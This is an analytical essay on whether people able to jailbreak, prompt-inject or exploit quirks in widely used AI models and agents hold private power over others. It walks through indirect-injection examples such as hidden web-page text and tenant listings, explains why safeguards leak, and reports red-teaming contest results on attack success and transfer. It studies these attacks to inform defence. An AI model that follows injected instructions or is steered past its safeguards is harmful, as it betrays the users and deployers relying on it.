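# Power held by people who can manipulate widely deployed AI systems

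## How people manipulate AI systems that many others rely on

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies that train these models and offer them to others are called providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, offer theirs to the public through the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to other firms that pay to build the models into their own products. An organisation that uses a model in its own service or decisions, such as an employer screening applications, is called a deployer. Providers and deployers both set rules for what the model should do, and some people are good at getting it to break those rules.

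People have manipulated public chatbots for about as long as the chatbots have existed. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described Alex Albert, a student who ran a website where visitors posted prompts that got round ChatGPT's restrictions and voted on which worked best. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed Albert in a tradition that goes back to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who hacked telephone systems, most famously by reproducing certain tones to make free calls. In 2023 most of this was play, but far more now depends on the models.

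### Many users, few models

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two counts cover different periods, and many people presumably appear in both.

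Organisations depend on the same few companies. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' spending, tracks which of its customers pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 56.8% of them did in October 2026. Of all Ramp's customers, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, with some paying more than one. Ramp's customers may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index also misses employees who use free tools and AI features built into other software, so a firm can rely on a model without being counted.

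Spending is even more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on direct connections to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact split. Spending also overstates the concentration of use, because open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 4% of spending in Menlo's figures but 19% of usage. Even so, many services that look unrelated rely on the same two or three models. Someone who learns how to mislead one of those models may have learned something about all the services that use it, though deployers add their own instructions and checks, which can interfere.

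Some AI systems now also act as agents, which do tasks through tools such as email, a browser or payments as well as answering questions. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; they had previously come with a $100 plan. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects, and it competes with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses at home and at work. At home, for example, a Dot can detect that a television its user bought has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves, or it can watch apartment listings across several websites. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus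 users worldwide*, reported that Dots would soon have their own email addresses.

### Why a model can confuse orders with information

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. Roughly, four things happen.

1. The deployer has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that sits ahead of the conversation. It might forbid sharing project details outside the organisation. The provider has put other rules into the model itself, by training.
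2. The worker types the request.
3. The agent's software fetches the emails, which other people wrote.
4. The software joins all of this into one long sequence of text, with markers showing where each part came from, and the model predicts what should follow.

Providers want the model to give these parts different weight. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the usual order of privilege, from highest to lowest, as the system prompt, the user, the earlier conversation and tool results. OpenAI's published rules for its models contain a similar ranking, the "Chain of Command", which assigns each instruction a level of authority so that the model can settle conflicts between the company, developers and users.

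A ranking alone does not solve the problem, because the model must also work out which parts of the text are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* divides every message into an instruction component, which is the behaviour it asks for, and a data component, which is content to process without acting on it. The division depends on context. An email that says "please send me the schedule" is something to report if the worker has asked for a summary, but something to act on if the worker has asked the agent to deal with whatever colleagues need. An agent with a fixed rule such as "emails are only data" would not be useful, because it could not carry out the second request.

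Databases once suffered from SQL injection, an attack similar to prompt injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form that expected a name or an address. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and does not distinguish data from instructions. Fortune (2025) quoted George Chalhoub of University College London as saying that prompt injection “collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions”.

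The markers in step 4 should help, but they often fail, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers evidence on why. The study used probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity what kind of text the model is treating a passage as. Text near the start of the sequence registered as system text whatever its marker, and this reading dropped quickly further along. That would explain why, in earlier studies, swapping the markers on system and user text often left a model's behaviour unchanged. The probe readings also predicted which injections would succeed. If this account is right, a marker is one of several cues, and a text's position or kind can outweigh it.

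### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and model quirks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from doing what its provider forbids. Metz's article describes a harmless case from 2023, when Mark Riedl, who studies AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to forecast the winner of the American college basketball tournament. The chatbot refused, so Riedl used a jailbreak, and it wrongly picked Gonzaga University. Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's strongest models, describes many as narrow, meaning that they unlock only one specific behaviour. Providers most fear universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

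Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. CSC Isle of Man, the island government's cyber-security office, distinguishes two forms. In the first, direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In a hypothetical case, a museum tells its chatbot to discuss only tickets and opening hours, and a visitor overrides that instruction with a message that gets the chatbot to write a limerick about giraffes. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people often use the two terms loosely, but the limerick breaks only the museum's rule and none of the AI provider's.

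An indirect injection sits in material that the model reads for someone else. Riedl tried this too. He added a line to his own web page, in white text that human visitors would not notice, listing Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary evil AI from a thought experiment, among his "notable friends". A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot named Roko as one of his friends. The line was more a false statement than a command, but it reached the model by the same route. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a landlord who hides text in an apartment listing so that an AI system searching for a tenant recommends that apartment whatever the tenant asked for. In that example, a person wanted help with one search, but a Dot can now watch such listings for weeks unsupervised.

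The last kind of manipulation exploits a model quirk, a regularity in a model's behaviour that its maker did not intend and that a person can use to advantage without breaking any safeguard. It requires no forbidden request or smuggled instruction. Suppose a public library asks a model to rank readers' suggestions for new books, and the model happens to rank a suggestion higher when it mentions the year of publication. A reader who notices this adds the year every time and gets more of the books he wants. He hasn't lied or broken any rule, but the library has bought books for a reason it never chose, and other readers' suggestions rank lower.

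An exploit is any repeatable way of using a jailbreak, an injection or a quirk to get a result that the system's operator did not intend. An exploit holder is a person or group that knows a working exploit.

The most useful way to distinguish these techniques is by their typical target. A jailbreak acts against the provider's rules. The person who typed it wanted the answer, and whether anyone else is harmed depends on what that person does next. An indirect injection acts against another user, who asks for one thing and gets another, usually without seeing the text responsible. Exploiting a quirk acts against an institution that relies on the model's output and, indirectly, against the people competing for the same place on its list. There are exceptions, such as a job applicant who hides an indirect injection in a CV to mislead an employer.

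### Safeguards and why they leak

As a first defence, providers train a model to refuse dangerous requests (refusal training) and to recognise and ignore injected instructions. Neither kind of training works in every case. OpenAI calls resistance to deliberate attack a long-standing challenge for machine learning as a whole.

As a second layer of protection outside the model, providers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. Since classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, which inconveniences honest users but creates what the company calls a safety margin. Someone who slightly evades the classifier will then usually get answers only to harmless requests that had been blocked as a precaution. Anthropic made the margin larger for its Claude Fable 5 model than in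 any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's post on those safeguards, when a classifier blocks a biology question, for example, the system passes the question to a model with less biological ability. After a reported bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique and acknowledged that the change would flag more innocent requests during ordinary coding.

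Providers also analyse usage for patterns of misuse after the fact, and they can warn, suspend or ban accounts. OpenAI also runs automated monitors for prompt injections, and values them because it can update them quickly against new attacks without retraining the model.

The remaining safeguards limit what an agent may do, on the assumption that something will eventually fool it. OpenAI runs some tools in a sandbox, a closed environment where a misled model can do little damage. It also lets users start an agent without logging it in to their accounts, and its agent asks for approval before making a purchase. Americans who use Dots approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge. These limits seem to offer the strongest protection against injection, because they don't depend on the model's ability to tell a trick from a request. But approvals only help if people read what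 they are approving, which works against the purpose of the product, since people want an agent so that they can stop paying attention.

No provider expects these layers to add up to a perfect defence. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. It compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which every program has, but adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them, whereas the possible wordings of a jailbreak are unlimited and testers can try only some of them. A provider could tighten its classifiers until almost nothing harmful got through, but it would refuse more legitimate requests as it did so.

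Injection is harder to fix because the model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem the way programmers could eliminate SQL injection. The Decoder reported a similar admission from OpenAI, and noted that the attack can come from anything an agent reads, including calendar invitations and shared documents. The programmer Simon Willison was glad to see OpenAI's security chief call the problem unsolved. He says he would let a friend use his logged-in browser because a friend who abused it would face social consequences, which an AI system does not.

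Imperfect safeguards can still be hard to beat. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them with permission to find weaknesses). None had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic described the effort in June 2026. Anthropic says it aims to make successful jailbreaks costly and laborious. This is a company's account of its own product, but if it is roughly right, people with unusual skill, time or money will have the strongest exploits, while everyone else uses the same models with their safeguards in place.

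Riedl's basketball forecast affected only Riedl, but his web page could change what a stranger learned about him from a chatbot. A landlord who used the same trick could influence where that stranger lives. Does skill at manipulating AI systems give a person power over others?

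## When the ability to exploit an AI system counts as private power

Political theorists use "power" in two senses. "Power to" is the ability to bring about an outcome, while "power over" is a relation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of "power over", which says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Riedl's jailbreak gave him the power to get a basketball forecast. The landlord who hides text in a listing has power over the tenant, who may rent a flat she would otherwise have turned down.

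Dahl's definition fits the library reader less well. The other readers do nothing differently because of him, and may never learn that he exists, but they get fewer of the books they asked for. With shared systems, then, "power over" has to include changing what others get as well as what they do. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the two senses are aspects of a single concept, because "power to" also depends on social relations. The library's budget is fixed, so the reader's ability to get his own books is also an ability to keep other people from getting theirs. Where nothing is scarce, as with a chatbot's basketball forecasts, someone can have "power to" without "power over".

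### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to bring the question of whether people must answer for what they do to others to the centre of political theory. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) defines domination as subjection to another person's arbitrary power of interference. A power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people would state them. They are dominated even if the holder never uses it. Pettit draws on a republican tradition whose standard example is the kindly master, and quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".

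Interference can also occur without domination. A fair law restricts what people do, but Pettit does not count it as dominating anyone if its makers are forced to track the common interests of those who live under it. He considers domination without interference worse than interference without domination. The historian Quentin Skinner, whom Pettit is arguing against, treats them as equally bad.

Suppose someone knows a working prompt injection against an agent that handles email for thousands of people, but doesn't use it out of decency. On Pettit's account, those people are still in a bad position because their plans depend on a stranger's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) lists three ways Pettit thinks one person can interfere with another's choice: removing an option, replacing it, or misrepresenting it. An injection could do any of these, for example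 by canceling a booking, changing its date, or telling the user that the hotel is full.

Treating the mere ability to exploit others as domination may make domination far too common. Strong people could overpower weaker ones and persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, so perhaps everybody dominates somebody. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit narrows the idea by requiring that the capacity be more or less ready for use and that its holder know about it. A library reader who has always written down the year of publication out of tidiness, without knowing that it influences the system, is therefore just lucky. A researcher who could probably find an exploit after six months of work has only potential power. Another approach counts only what a person can do without risking a penalty from others, in which case most strong people would not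 dominate weaker ones.

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks these limits don't go far enough. Pettit says that a mugger with a gun in a park dominates his victim, since he has her at his mercy. Gädeke thinks he dominates her only if the surrounding society supports his power, because only robust power counts as domination. An ordinary mugger's power is opportunistic and disappears when a policeman walks by. In a society where courts and neighbours tolerate attacks on women, a man's power over a woman is robust. It survives changes in circumstances because many other people help to sustain it, and it marks her as someone of lower standing.

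Most exploit holders resemble the ordinary mugger, because their ability depends on a flaw that the provider wants to fix and ends when the provider fixes it. If Gädeke is right, it is usually a mistake to call them dominators. But they can still do a lot of damage, alone or in large numbers, so a weaker concept is useful. Private power is the ability of people without public office to change what others get or do, without those others' consent and without having to answer for it. It does not require a lasting difference in standing, but it does require more than power over others, because someone who must explain and make good what they do to others does not have private power.

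### Schneier's account of hacking

In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier extends the idea of a hack from computers to any system of rules. A hack is something the system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. In 1975, for instance, a Formula 1 team brought a six-wheeled car that everyone assumed was illegal, but the rules did not specify how many wheels a car could have. Tax loopholes are also hacks, and Schneier describes tax lawyers and accountants as an industry that searches the tax code for vulnerabilities.

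Schneier's definition of a hack varies. The version quoted in *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)* (2023) adds that a hack comes "at the expense of someone else affected by the system", which means that a hack always involves power over others. Without that clause, a hack may harm nobody. Using a model quirk to get more library books is a hack under either version. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because Schneier's earlier essay for the Belfer Center, *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), distinguishes hacking from cheating, and jailbreaks usually break a rule that the provider has stated, even though the software allows them.

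Schneier also claims that hacks mostly serve people who are already powerful. The rich can spend more on looking for hacks and hiring experts. They also get more out of each hack, since a loophole that saves 1% is worth more to someone with more income. And they can influence the officials who decide whether to forbid the hack or let it become normal. Schneier's examples include Uber and Airbnb, which worked around local regulations, and the US National Security Agency, which he thinks is probably the world's most effective hacker.

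These examples are not a count, and there are counterexamples. The Belfer Center essay itself mentions DoNotPay, a free service that automated appeals against parking tickets and helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses the example of facial recognition to argue that attacks on a machine-learning system may come from the people subjected to it, who rarely have much say in how it is built or used. Securing such a system can then suppress dissent. In *Hacking and the Social Contract*, a reviewer of Schneier's book complains that it reduces complicated cases to simple questions of power and wealth.

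Schneier's reasons seem to apply unequally to AI systems. Searching for a jailbreak takes a chat window and some patience, which Alex Albert had as a student in 2023, so money may matter less for discovery than it does in tax law. Money matters more after discovery, because a recruitment agency that finds a quirk in a hiring model can use it to improve thousands of applications, while a student who finds the same quirk can improve one. Normalisation also favours large organisations, and it could turn an opportunistic power into a robust one. If deployers came to accept a certain manipulation as normal, they would not patch it, and the holder's advantage might then meet even Gädeke's stricter test.

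### The argument and its weak points

The case for thinking that exploit holders have private power can be set out as five premises.

1. Important decisions pass through few AI systems.
2. One exploit reaches many of those decisions.
3. Few people know the exploit.
4. It lasts long enough to use.
5. Its holder answers to nobody.

If a single exploit meets all of these conditions, its holder can change what many people get, and those people can do little about it. Showing that different exploits meet different conditions is not enough.

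**Few systems.** The best data on shared decision systems come from hiring, before employers used language models for it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play short games and recommended some of them based on the results. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics assessed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and did not recommend 41.8% of them. The study treats these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than any employer could read.

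The 156 employers that used Pymetrics shared a vendor, but not necessarily a model. Pymetrics trained a classifier for each client, using the game results of at least 50 people already in the job, and only 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company. The same may be true of language models, since two deployers can pay the same provider and still use different versions, instructions and cut-offs. Market shares therefore can't show how many decisions depend on one model. A count of decisions by model and version could, if it also recorded how often the model's output determined the result.

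Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, raise a different objection, that sharing an algorithm may not be so bad. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Critics fear that a candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them, but the next firm will hire the candidate ranked second on a shared list. This seems right about the total number of people left without jobs, but it doesn't do much to answer the worry about manipulation. With a fixed number of jobs, a candidate who tricks the shared ranking to climb out of the bottom ten pushes someone else into it.

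**Wide reach.** A trick that works on one model may fail on the next, even when many decisions run through related models. Twelve of the pymetrics games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, but different employers' models favoured different ways of playing. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. Someone who learned to play the games in a way that one model favoured might therefore not have carried the benefit to an application with another employer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about the same individual.

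The disagreement was only partial. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, more than chance would produce. Applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models also tend to be wrong about the same things. But two models that misjudge the same CV can still respond quite differently to a sentence hidden in it. Tests therefore need to measure transfer, which is how often an exploit found on one model works on another. They should use real services, with the deployers' own instructions and checks in place, because a high success rate on models without these might not carry over to the services.

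Whether the ability to exploit an AI system counts as private power depends partly on how few people have it. Exploits for chatbots are hard to keep secret. Anyone with an account can experiment, people enjoy showing off what they find, and two people can find the same trick independently. Some exploits are also visible in use, such as a line hidden on a web page, which anyone can read in the page's source. However, published exploits are a biased sample, because people who profit from an exploit have good reason not to disclose it. How scarce the skill is remains an empirical question. The most useful figure would be the rate of rediscovery, meaning how often separate groups of testers, working without contact, find the same exploit within a month or so. If they usually do, keeping an exploit secret gives its finder little advantage.

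**Long life.** Providers can act quickly against exploits they know about, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier after the Fable 5 bypass. Schneier's comparison with tax law suggests when to expect a quick response. A 2017 American law capped the deduction for property taxes from the following year, and people tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 tax early. The tax authority ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly wasn't allowed. The same law contained a mistake that gave bereaved military families surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Fixing that required another law, which Congress did not pass until December 2019.

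A publicised jailbreak is like the early tax payment because one company is responsible for it and wants it fixed. Quirks may be closer to the mistake about military families. The deployer may not know that its ranking favours a certain phrase, the provider may not know that anyone ranks things that way, and each could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. So the objection is strong for publicised jailbreaks but much weaker for little-known quirks. To test it, someone would have to measure the time from an exploit's first profitable use to its repair, because counting from the first report would leave out the months when its holder was already making money.

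Accountability can limit the power of people who can exploit an AI system. They are subject to the law, which makes fraud a crime. Providers can also close their accounts, and employers can dismiss a candidate who lied. Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) describes dominating power as power that a person can use "with impunity and at will", and somebody who expects to be caught has no impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination explains that a penalty can reduce domination even if the harmful act remains physically possible.

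Penalties only work if someone notices the exploit, however. The tenant whose agent skipped the best flats has no way of knowing there is anything to complain about. Exploiting a quirk may also break no rule, so a victim who did find out would have nobody to complain to. To judge how well penalties work, we would need to know how often someone identified the holder and made them stop or pay, as a share of all uses, including those only an audit would uncover. I expect this share to vary more between kinds of exploit than between providers.

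The premises are also hard to satisfy together. Each use of an exploit gives someone a chance to notice it, so a holder who uses it at every opportunity will probably lose it sooner. Using it less can keep it secret, but then it changes fewer decisions. Exploits that are widely used, secret and long-lived should therefore be rare, unless nobody is looking for them.

### What an exploit is worth

A simple measure puts most of these considerations together:

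value = decisions reached per month × success rate × gain per success × months before repair

Suppose a shop owner finds a phrase that sometimes makes AI shopping agents prefer her product. If agents make 50,000 relevant choices a month, the phrase changes 2% of them, and each changed choice earns her $20, she gains 1,000 sales and $20,000 a month. The exploit is worth $40,000 if the provider takes two months to repair the flaw, but only $2,000 if the repair takes three days, or a tenth of a month.

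Repair time also determines whether searching for an exploit is worthwhile. If the shop owner had spent $5,000 finding the phrase, she would need it to work for about a week to break even. Quick repair therefore limits the damage from each exploit and gives people less reason to look for the next one.

Rivals reduce the exploit's value further. If five shops in the same market use the phrase and split the same extra sales equally, each makes a fifth as much as one shop would alone. They may also attract attention sooner, which would shorten the exploit's life for all of them. The table uses the same invented numbers.

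| Shops using the phrase | Time before repair | Value to each shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | $40,000 |
| 1 | 3 days | $2,000 |
| 5 | 2 months | $8,000 |
| 5 | half a month | $2,000 |

Equal sharing is a simplification. If every shop uses the phrase, it may no longer set any of them apart, and its value could fall to nothing. By contrast, one person getting an answer from a jailbreak does not stop others from getting one, so extra users matter mainly because they lead to an earlier fix.

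"Decisions reached" means decisions that the holder can try to influence, which may be far fewer than the system makes. The average pymetrics applicant submitted only 1.24 applications, so a lone applicant with a perfect exploit would have reached about one decision, though a job can be a large gain. Someone who coached thousands of applicants for a fee would have reached thousands. The same secret can be worth much more to some people than to others, which supports Schneier's point that the already powerful are better placed to use a hack.

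The measure counts only what the holder gains, so it captures "power to" but not "power over." Measuring power over others requires replacing the holder's gain with other people's losses. If each of the shop owner's extra sales left a customer with a product worth $30 less to them than the one they would have bought, customers would lose $60,000 over the two months while she made $40,000, and competitors would lose profits as well. The measure also leaves out accountability. A cautious holder would subtract the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so a $40,000 exploit would not be worth using if it carried a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine.

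### Five familiar cases

A locksmith can open most of the doors in a street. The skill works on many houses because few kinds of lock are in common use, and it lasts for years because people seldom replace their locks. Despite this large capacity, he has very little private power, because he has to visit one door at a time and burglary is a serious crime that householders notice. A careless reading of Pettit would imply that the whole street lives at his mercy. If the police ignored burglary, the locksmith would have more private power with the same skill.

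A **tax adviser** comes much closer. One tax code governs everybody, and its loopholes can stay open for years. Schneier describes the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", in which companies moved profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with low taxes. He cites an estimate that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. Other taxpayers bear the cost without having agreed to it, and if the arrangement is legal, nobody has to answer for it. The adviser shares this power with the client, who supplies the profits. The well-known loopholes aren't secret, since thousands of advisers know them, but few people have enough income to make them worth using, which restricts their use just as well as secrecy would. The third premise should therefore say that few people can use the exploit, whether because others don't know it or because they can't afford to act on it.

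A **search-engine optimiser** helps websites rank higher. Some of this work improves the sites themselves, for example by making pages clearer, and the search engine's designers want more of it. Hedden and Raghavan describe gaming as improving one's prospects without improving one's merit, and only gaming raises the question of private power. When it works, it pushes other sites down and sends searchers to worse pages, without the consent of either. But optimisers have many competitors, and when everyone in a market pays for the same tricks, most of the advantage cancels out and the expense hurts whoever can't afford it. The individual optimiser has a little private power, which lasts until competitors catch up or the search engine changes its ranking.

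A **fast trader** uses computers to act on prices before others can. According to the Belfer Center essay, the designers of early markets neither intended nor anticipated this. Each trade usually gains very little, so the profit comes from making many of them. Nobody needs to keep the method secret, because the equipment is expensive enough to keep most people out. Slower traders chose to trade, which is a kind of consent, though they may not have known how much their slowness would cost them. Whether fast trading is private power depends mostly on whether exchanges and regulators can see the trades and change the rules. If they can, the trader has power over others but must answer for its use. If they can't keep up, the trader's position is more like the tax adviser's.

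A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun usually has only "power to". If the result is a rude limerick, nobody else loses anything, and the gain per success in the formula is zero dollars. The case is harder when the hobbyist gets past a safeguard that matters. Schneier's post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) notes that the restrictions meant to stop that model from helping with cyberattacks lasted only days. Someone who breaks such a restriction for fun may gain the ability to attack others without wanting to use it. By Pettit's standard, good intentions don't remove the problem, because the potential victims never agreed to rely on them. How much private power the hobbyist has depends on what the jailbreak unlocks, how soon the provider closes it, and whether anyone could trace an attack to the person responsible.

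## How unevenly the skill is spread, and whether safeguards concentrate it

An exploit is worth less to its holder when many other people can find it too. The best evidence on how many people can find exploits comes from contests where organisers record every attempt by invited outsiders to attack AI models. These records include failures, which attackers elsewhere rarely publish, so they show how much effort each success takes and how many people succeed.

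### A contest with 464 attackers

Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several providers. In the contest, 464 people attacked 13 models from nine providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

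The contest had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could write one piece of the material it would read next. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. A program checked what the agent had done, and a language model graded whether its reply revealed anything.

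After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about one in 31. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but beat Opus in only 13. A model's score on hard science questions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks, and the provider's training seems to have mattered more.

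Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, because the contest was easier for attackers than ordinary use. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess at both. The organisers also asked providers to turn off any extra classifiers, and they ran most of the models without the step-by-step reasoning that may help a model detect an attack. The providers have since released stronger models.

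The rates also understate what a good attacker can do, because they average over every attempt, including first drafts. About one in 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 worked. But when the organisers reran attacks on the same Claude or GPT model they had already beaten, at least half worked again. Someone who already has a working attack on a well-defended model therefore has a large advantage over someone still looking for one.

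### Effort and talent

Attempts and successes in the contest were very unevenly spread, with the top 50 participants making about 88% of each. Dividing those shares by the number of people gives the following rough figures.

| | Top 50 participants | Other 414 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
| Successes per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

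The top 50 contestants tried sixty times as often as everybody else, but their attempts succeeded at no higher a rate on average. Counting only successes would make them look sixty times as good, but most of the inequality in this contest seems to come from differences in effort.

Skill may still have played a part. The calculation assumes that the 50 people with the most attempts also had the most successes, but they may not be the same people. The 88% is also approximate. If the top 50 had made 86% of the attempts and had 90% of the successes, they would have succeeded 3.3% of the time and the others 2.3%, a noticeable difference in skill. Participants also chose their own targets, so if the best attackers spent their time on the hardest models and scenarios, their success rate would understate their ability.

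The other 414 were not ordinary users either. They had all signed up to attack AI models, and together they beat some of the best-known models about a thousand times. The contest compares very keen people with moderately keen ones and leaves out the vast majority of users, who never try to attack a model.

The attacks themselves show better signs of rare talent. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups, so four people out of 464 supplied the four most widely useful templates.

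The search method partly produced this apparent concentration. Texts that closely resemble each other usually have the same author, so a search for near-copies will tend to find one person's work. Other participants may have had equally general tricks that they reworded each time. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, which shows that separate attackers can arrive at almost the same text, perhaps because they all knew an older technique. Still, the four individuals show that someone with a template that works in half of all scenarios doesn't have to start again for each target.

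### How far an attack travels

An exploit can give its holder power over many services if it transfers from one model to others. To measure transfer, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, did well against other weak models but worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus.

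| Where the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits something basic about how all these models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models. If so, the few people who can beat the best-defended model can also beat nearly all the others, but most of the many people who can beat a weak model can't beat a better-defended one.

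This is limited evidence, partly because it rests on only 44 attacks. They came from the 13 scenarios in which Opus failed at all, and if those were the easiest scenarios, attacks on them would do well against any model. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would inflate transfer. The number of people who wrote the 44 attacks would settle how rare the talent is, since two people would suggest a much rarer talent than thirty.

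Still, the results suggest that an injection that beats a strong model is more likely to work on other models than a trick for the hiring games at pymetrics was to work on other systems. However, the tests covered only bare models, without any instructions or checks added by a deployer.

### How the field thins out against stronger safeguards

Participants in the Gray Swan contest needed only one success in one scenario to score. Anthropic has set a harder task in a series of tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Attackers had to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to every question on a list about dangerous weapons.

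*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. Those 183 worked for an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the graders required full detail, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports combined. The defence would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is a serious drawback.

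A public demonstration in February 2025 used a more practical version and a list of eight questions. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Only one of the four, a team of two, used a method that Anthropic accepted as universal. So about 1% of participants passed every question, and 0.3% found a universal jailbreak. The four shared the $55,000 in prizes. Anthropic counted only participants who had passed the first question, so the proportions among everyone who tried may be lower.

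The safeguards in both tests protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The more useful finding is that hundreds of people could get a little way past the safeguards and a handful could get all the way. The demonstration was easier than a real attack would have been, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have responded to what it saw.

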